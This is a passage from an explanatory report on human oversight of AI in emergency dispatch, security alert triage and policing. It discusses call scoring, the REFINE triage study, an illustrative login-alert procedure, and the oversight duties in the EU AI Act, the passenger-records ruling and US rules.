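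Full coverage makes rare mistakes easier to find. If a dispatcher makes a serious mistake in 10 calls a year and supervisors review a random 2% of her calls, they have only an 18% chance of seeing any of those mistakes. A program that scores every call could find most of them. The contract costs $68,000 a year, or about 11 cents a call.

The program will make mistakes too. If it wrongly flagged just 2% of calls, supervisors would have to examine 12,000 false flags a year, as many calls as they had to review before. They should also keep reviewing a small random sample, without seeing the scores, to find bad calls that the program missed.

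Dispatchers may also start following the script even when they should depart from it. If a caller is whispering because a burglar is downstairs, a good dispatcher might skip several questions and ask her to tap the phone for yes. A program that counts follow-up questions could give that call a low score. After a few such scores, the dispatcher may read out every question, because following the script doesn't lower the score.

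It is unclear how often this would happen, and Buono's report includes no data on it. Many departures from a script are mistakes, which scoring may reduce. A complete record could also protect dispatchers whose good decisions would otherwise go unnoticed. Long Beach could test the effect of scoring by having experienced supervisors judge a sample of departures from before and after the launch, without knowing the dates or the scores. The scoring works if bad departures become rarer and good ones don't. In the meantime, a low score for a departure should not count against anyone until a supervisor has listened to the call.

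Scoring would do the most damage if it measured whether dispatchers followed AI advice. Seattle's dispatchers face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. If a centre marked them down for it, they would officially still have the final say but would be penalised for using it. The program that gives advice and the program that scores calls may also share a flaw, especially if one company supplies both, and dispatchers would then score well for following bad advice.

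The same monitoring can help staff. A Texas district described in CISA's fact sheet is testing a program that alerts supervisors when a dispatcher has handled several tragic calls or spent a long time on a very stressful one. Dispatchers will probably welcome this more if the information isn't included in their evaluations.

### When the right answer changes

Even a good procedure goes out of date. In an example from *REFINE*, the 2026 paper on software that may close only harmless alerts, analysts need to escalate an alert about an internet address that attackers use until the organisation blocks that address, after which such alerts are usually safe to dismiss. Experts also disagree at any given time. *REFINE* cites interviews by Kokulu and colleagues, which found that analysts and their managers disagreed, and it treats analysts' conflicting decisions on similar alerts as differences in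 standards, not simply as errors.

The system therefore learns a security centre's current standards from its recent decisions, in these steps:

1. A language model reads 100 past alerts, along with the analysts' decisions, and writes instructions for sorting them.
2. Another part of the system tries the instructions on five alerts at a time, giving priority to threats that they missed, and a language model revises them.
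3. Each promising revision faces all 100 alerts. The system picks the most accurate version that escalates everything the analysts escalated. If no version does, people keep handling all the alerts.
4. Once the instructions are in use, people check a sample of the alerts that the software closed. A single missed threat, or a significant fall in accuracy, starts the process again with new alerts.

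The researchers tried this on four types of alert from a large company's security centre. For each type, they tested the instructions on 150 alerts that arrived after the original 100. The table gives averages over three attempts. The last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracy.

| Type of alert | Threats among the 150 alerts | Threats missed | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
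| Fraudulent emails | 66 | 0 | 34% |
| Suspicious programs on a computer | 60 | About 12 | 76% |
| Attempts to steal login credentials | 19 | 0 | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 0 | 98% |

In the suspicious-program test, the system missed about one threat in five, though it had missed none of the earlier threats. Two rival methods missed 42% and 51%. But the same language model without special instructions missed 23%, so the tuning helped it catch only about two more threats out of 60. The perfect results also come from small samples. The last test had only five threats, so the true miss rate could be as high as 45%.

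The credential alerts show how quickly standards can become outdated. The system's accuracy fell from 91% on the original alerts to 54% on the later ones, mostly because new security software and new employees' applications had started setting off alerts. About 88% of the harmless alerts came from programs that had not appeared before. The system escalated many of these alerts, which wasted analysts' time but did not cause it to miss any threats.

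*REFINE* doesn't test the most important part of its proposal, the repeated updating in step 4. It reports no result showing that accuracy recovers after an update. The system also treats the analysts' decisions as correct, so it can learn their mistakes.

Frequent changes also make auditing harder, because an auditor has to know which rule applied on the day. A centre can number each version, record that number with every decision and have a named person approve each change. Readable instructions also help. Those from *REFINE* were about 4,000 to 7,600 tokens (words or parts of words) long, which someone could read in half an hour, while one rival method's reached 58,000.

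### A procedure for one type of alert

The illustrative procedure below combines points from the guidance and research in the previous sections, but nobody has tested it as a whole. It is for a company whose software scores about 20,000 logins a day for signs that a thief is using an employee's account.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Threshold owner | The head of security sets the threshold and writes down why. She treats a missed theft as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives 9.1%. She reviews this every three months, or sooner if alerts go unread. |
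| Time limit | An analyst decides within 30 minutes. If nobody does, the software signs the account out and asks for a new login. For accounts that control safety equipment, it calls the duty manager instead. |
| Required evidence | The analyst checks the login record and what the account did next, and phones the employee on a number from the staff directory. An AI summary does not count as evidence. |
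| Reason for overriding | An analyst who rejects the software's recommendation picks a reason from a short list and links to a record that supports it. Accepting the recommendation takes just as many steps. |
| Unflagged cases | Someone who doesn't handle these alerts examines ten unflagged logins a day, half of them from just below the threshold. The team also stages ten harmless account thefts a month. |
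| Outage | If the software stops scoring logins for ten minutes, a warning appears on every analyst's screen. Analysts then check every administrator who logs in from a new country. |
| Switching off | Any shift leader can stop the automatic sign-outs, and must do so if they wrongly affect more than 20 people in a day or if someone has changed the software without testing it. Only the head of security can restart them. |

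Suppose a payroll clerk's account logs in from abroad at 2.10 in the morning, and the software estimates a 15% chance that the account has been stolen. The analyst looks at the login and notes her own opinion before she opens the software's recommendation. She finds that the account has just started forwarding its email to an outside address, and the clerk doesn't answer the phone. At 2.31 she signs the account out and records the forwarding as her evidence. If she had been busy with another alert, the software would have signed the account out at 2.40, which at worst would make a clerk on holiday log in again.

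If the clerk had answered and explained everything, the analyst would have closed the alert. The cancellation should then replace the original message for everyone who received it. Otherwise, someone might act on the original, as the principal did at Kenwood High School.

The daily sample of unflagged logins is too small to measure how many thefts the software misses. Even if reviewers examined ten purely random logins every day for a year and found no thefts, the software could still have missed around 6,000 among 7.3 million logins. Reviewers use the sample to find unexpected problems, such as a whole office whose logins the software never scores, and use the staged thefts to estimate the software's sensitivity.

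The company also needs a rule for when the software misses too many of the staged thefts. If it misses three or more of the month's ten, the company could apply the outage rule while continuing to run the software. Software that catches 90% of such thefts would still fail this test by chance in about 7% of months, or a little less than once a year. That is tolerable because the extra checks only take up some of the analysts' time while the developers look for a fault.

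## What does the law require of the human check?

EU law will require human oversight of many emergency and police AI systems, but mostly not until December 2027. In the United States, a 2025 memorandum directs federal agencies to provide human oversight for their riskiest uses of AI. These texts describe reviewers' training and powers in some detail, but none explicitly requires an agency to measure how many of the AI's mistakes reviewers catch.

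### Which systems does the EU AI Act cover?

The AI Act, which came into force in 2024, sets detailed duties for the makers and users of "high-risk" systems. The high-risk uses listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* include remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, and software that classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets the order in which they respond.

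Police uses on the list include lie detectors and software that rates the reliability of evidence, profiles people during an investigation, or estimates someone's risk of committing a crime or becoming a victim. Border uses include risk scores for travellers, tools for examining asylum and visa applications, and systems that identify people, except travel document checks. Network defence is not listed, though safety components of critical digital infrastructure are.

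Another entry covers software that monitors and evaluates workers. A program like the one in Long Beach would probably count as high-risk if a European call centre used it to score its dispatchers.

A system can be high-risk even if a person makes every decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of an assistant that transcribes an emergency call, compares it with past calls and checks for signs of a life-threatening condition. This example closely matches the Copenhagen program. The table combines the Commission's emergency examples with the examples in its *Law Enforcement*.

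| What the software does | On the high-risk list? |
|---|---|
| Warns a call-taker that a caller may be describing a life-threatening emergency | Yes |
| Finds life-threatening calls in the queue before anyone answers them | Yes |
| Transcribes a call and picks out keywords, without classifying the call | No |
| Recommends how many fire crews to send to a wildfire, and where | Yes |
| Monitors weather or earthquakes without a link to dispatch | No |
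| Detects weapons, gunshots or a stance that suggests someone is holding a weapon | Not under the law enforcement entries |

The last row is surprising because a gun detector like the one at Kenwood High School would fall outside those entries, despite the danger of a false alert, since it looks for objects and doesn't assess individuals. The classification depends on what the software evaluates, which may not reflect how much harm a mistake would do. The Commission could still change some of these answers, because its advice refers to draft guidelines.

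The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service could therefore use a profiling program without meeting these duties, but a police force using the same program to find suspects would have to meet them.

### When do the duties start?

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier delayed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list, including those for law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Under the amended *Article 113*, they will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

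Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities have even longer, until 2 August 2030, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. A call centre that already uses a triage program may therefore have almost four more years to comply.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the technical standards and the national bodies that are supposed to assess compliance were late. The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. This duty is separate from the duty to assign trained people to oversee high-risk systems.

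### What must an overseer be able to do?

The Act divides the work between the provider, which makes the system, and the deployer, such as the call centre or police force that uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable them to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
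- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, for example with a stop button.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator.

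The Copenhagen dispatcher already had one of these powers, because she could ignore an alert. She may not have been able to interpret it, since the program gave no reasons. She might still have understood it well enough if somebody had told her how few alerts were real and what kinds of call the program tended to miss.

The duty about automation bias is the weakest of the five, because a provider could probably meet it with a warning in the manual, and warnings may do little to stop people from following bad advice. The provider would probably not have to show that the warning changes anyone's decisions.

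### Two people for a biometric match

For remote biometric identification, the Act also bars a deployer from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Under the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two may work for different organisations, and one may be the system's operator.

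The rule protects people from wrong matches, but the police will also miss more of the people they want. Suppose each reviewer confirms 90% of correct matches and 5% of false ones, like the simulated analyst in the earlier calculations. If their errors are independent, two reviewers will both confirm 81% of the correct matches and only 0.25% of the false ones. Out of every 1,000 false matches, two or three will lead to action, compared with 50 under a single reviewer.

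Most of that benefit disappears if the second reviewer simply trusts the first. The Act requires separate verification but does not specify how separate it must be. The safest reading is that the second reviewer shouldn't know the first one's answer.

The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match can be especially harmful in these uses because the deployer can detain people. The text does not limit the exception to urgent cases, where it would be reasonable because an officer watching a live camera may not have time to find a colleague.

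Police who search stored images for a suspect have further duties under Article 26. They usually need authorisation from a court or similar authority, which they must request within 48 hours. They don't need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect if it relies on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. They must record each use in the police file, and they may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on a match alone.

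### The passenger-records ruling

An EU court has ruled on what a human check should involve. Under the EU's Passenger Name Record Directive, airlines send booking data to a national unit in each country. The unit's software compares the data with databases and risk criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. If the unit confirms a match, it passes the case to the police or another authority, which may question or arrest the traveller.

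The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's version of the law. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the court let the system continue but held that governments must limit their use of it to what is strictly necessary. For example, they may not collect data on flights within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable.

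EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* reports that the automated analysis was wrong about five out of six people it flagged, according to European Commission figures that the court cited. That is a positive predictive value of about 17%, almost the same as the Copenhagen program's. But a false match here could lead the police to detain a traveller who had only booked a flight, whereas a false alert in Copenhagen sent an ambulance to somebody who had asked for help.

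The Directive already required a person to review every match individually. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, the court added that each country must give its reviewers clear, precise and objective criteria for verifying a match. Two reviewers who see the same booking should then reach the same answer for the same reasons. If the traveller challenges the decision, a judge can also check it against the criteria.

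The table shows how much the quality of the review matters in a hypothetical case where the software flags 600 people, 100 of them correctly. It assumes that reviewers confirm 90% of the correct matches.

| Review | Correct matches passed on | False matches passed on | Share of cases passed on that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 500 | 83% |
| Reviewers confirm 5% of false matches | 90 | 25 | 22% |
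| Reviewers confirm half of false matches | 90 | 250 | 74% |

In the last row, a person has reviewed every match, but about three in four of the people whose cases reach the police are still innocent. Under a rule that only required somebody to look at each match, careless review would count as much as careful review. The court's criteria could help prevent careless review, but only if reviewers follow them.

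The court also ruled out self-learning systems for this work, as EU Reporter notes. Such a system could change its own criteria without human review, and its reasoning might be too opaque for anyone to tell why it flagged a particular traveller. The reviewer then couldn't check the reason for the flag, and the traveller would have nothing specific to contest in court. The ruling goes further than the AI Act, which allows machine learning in high-risk systems as long as people can oversee it.

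The ruling also gives travellers a role in catching errors. After the administrative procedure ends, those affected must be able to decide whether to go to court, knowing all the relevant facts. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), this seems to mean that authorities must notify people about confirmed matches, which most national laws did not expressly require.

EDRi objects that a system with so many errors is plainly unsuitable for fighting terrorism, and that manual review should not have made it acceptable. The error rate alone doesn't prove this, because a system that is usually wrong can still be worth using. But the figure of five in six doesn't show that this system is worth using either. It seems to come from the reviews themselves, so it leaves out the wanted people the software missed and the innocent people the reviewers wrongly confirmed.

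EDRi's objection is stronger if it means that human review could excuse almost any error rate. Verfassungsblog points out that the court never specified how many false matches would make a system disproportionate. The ruling therefore leaves open whether software that was wrong 99 times in 100 would still be lawful if a person checked every match.

### The American rules

The main US federal rules come from an Office of Management and Budget memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt its minimum practices, and must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply.

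The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for decisions in safety-critical functions of emergency services. It presumes the same of several law enforcement uses, including suspect identification, facial recognition and weapon detection. Federal police would therefore normally have to treat a gun detector as high-impact, although the same detector falls outside the EU's law enforcement entries.

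Under the memorandum, AI can count as high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. This partly addresses an argument an agency might make, that the AI's output is not the principal basis for a decision because a human reviewer makes it. An official who decides that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact must explain why in writing, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

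Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes and assess its likely effects. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review that assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Operators need regular training and assessment on the specific system. People affected by a decision must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

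The memorandum doesn't require human approval for every action. It gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, where waiting for a person would be impracticable. Earthquake warnings fit this description. The agency must still decide who oversees such a system and who is accountable for it.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any minimum practice if following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still justified. Limited pilot projects are also exempt if the officer approves them and the agency follows the practices where practicable.

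Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices, though Vought encourages them to. The memorandum also excludes AI that is part of a national security system and refers agencies to separate policies. These include the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI, its directive on autonomous weapons, and the intelligence agencies' principles of AI ethics.

That list shows the position in April 2025. The government can replace a memorandum or an internal policy without passing a law, and this memorandum replaced an earlier one. An agency should therefore check the current version of each before relying on it.

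The memorandum covers only federal agencies, so it does not bind city police or county emergency call centres. In 2020, Washington State passed its own law on government use of facial recognition. If an agency uses the technology for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, the law requires "meaningful human review", which it defines as review by one or more people trained in the system who have the authority to change the decision. The agency must also test the system under operational conditions before using it for such decisions. Police may not treat a match as their only basis for probable cause, the level of suspicion they need for an arrest.

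The Washington law does not cover other kinds of AI, such as the medical prompts that Seattle's dispatchers began receiving without a completed public evaluation.

### Do any of these rules require proof that review works?

The table compares the four texts.

| | EU AI Act | Passenger-records ruling | US memorandum | Washington State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | People assigned by the deployer; two for biometric matches, with exceptions | A person in the national unit, for every match | Suitable human oversight, plus human review for people affected, where appropriate | One or more trained people |
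| Competence | Necessary competence, training and support | Able to apply clear, precise and objective criteria | Regular training and assessment on the specific system | Training in the system's limits and how to interpret its output |
| Power to override | Disregard, override, reverse or stop | Reject a match before it reaches the police | Suitable intervention, with a fail-safe where practicable | Change the decision |
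| Record | Automatic logs for at least six months | Documentation of the processing, including the review | Impact assessment with a signed acceptance of risk | Records that allow audits of how the agency uses the system |

The American memorandum comes closest to requiring evidence that the human check works, since it calls for testing, assessment of operators and continued monitoring. But an agency could test the software without its reviewers and assess the reviewers with an online quiz. Both results might look excellent even if the reviewers accepted most of the software's mistakes during a busy shift.

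The EU requirement that people can oversee a system "effectively" could in principle demand more. A regulator could interpret it to mean that a provider must show that people using the system correct its errors, or it could decide that a clear screen and a working stop button are enough. The technical standards that were overdue in 2026 could settle much of this.

The records have a similar weakness. An automatic log may show that an alert appeared at 2:10 and an officer confirmed it at 2:11, but not what else she examined, why she agreed, or how many other alerts were waiting. An investigator would need all three to tell a careful decision from a hurried one.

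### Does the duty protect people or move the blame?

The best argument for a legal duty is that it gives reviewers powers and resources that an employer might otherwise refuse. Suppose a border officer must check 600 matches in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 48 seconds for each. Under the AI Act, she could argue that her employer has failed to give her the necessary support, rather than only complain that she has too little time. Innocent travellers benefit too, because the authority cannot defend an arrest by claiming that the computer decided.

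Review can also prevent a lot of harm. If the figure of five in six is roughly right, reviewers kept most of the people flagged by the passenger software from becoming police cases. If the duty were abolished because reviewers are imperfect, but the software stayed in use, those travellers would need some other protection.

Critics can counter that the officer did not choose the software, the threshold or the number of staff. If she confirms a false match after 48 seconds, the log will show her name beside the mistake, but it may not name the managers whose decisions made that mistake likely. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains that, if the technology causes harm, it will matter how closely the person followed the instructions. The inquiry could then focus on the officer's last click and overlook the decisions that left her so little time.

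A duty of review may also help an unreliable system win approval, as Ben Green argued in his criticism of oversight policies. The passenger-records ruling lends some support to his argument, because the court allowed a system that was usually wrong to continue with a human check. But the court also limited what data governments could collect and barred self-learning software, so it did not rely on reviewers alone.

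The AI Act places its oversight duties on the provider and the deployer, which in police and emergency work will normally be organisations. It does not make the individual reviewer legally responsible for the system. This reduces the risk of scapegoating, but the reviewer's employer could still discipline her, or she could be sued under other laws.

How much the duty protects people depends largely on what happens after a mistake. It is fair to hold the officer responsible if she had ten minutes, saw a passport photograph that clearly didn't match and confirmed the alert anyway. But if she had 48 seconds and saw only a score, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed her job. An inquiry can tell these cases apart only if the agency recorded the time available, the evidence on the screen and the length of the queue. Requiring agencies to keep these records would make it harder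 for managers to blame careful reviewers.
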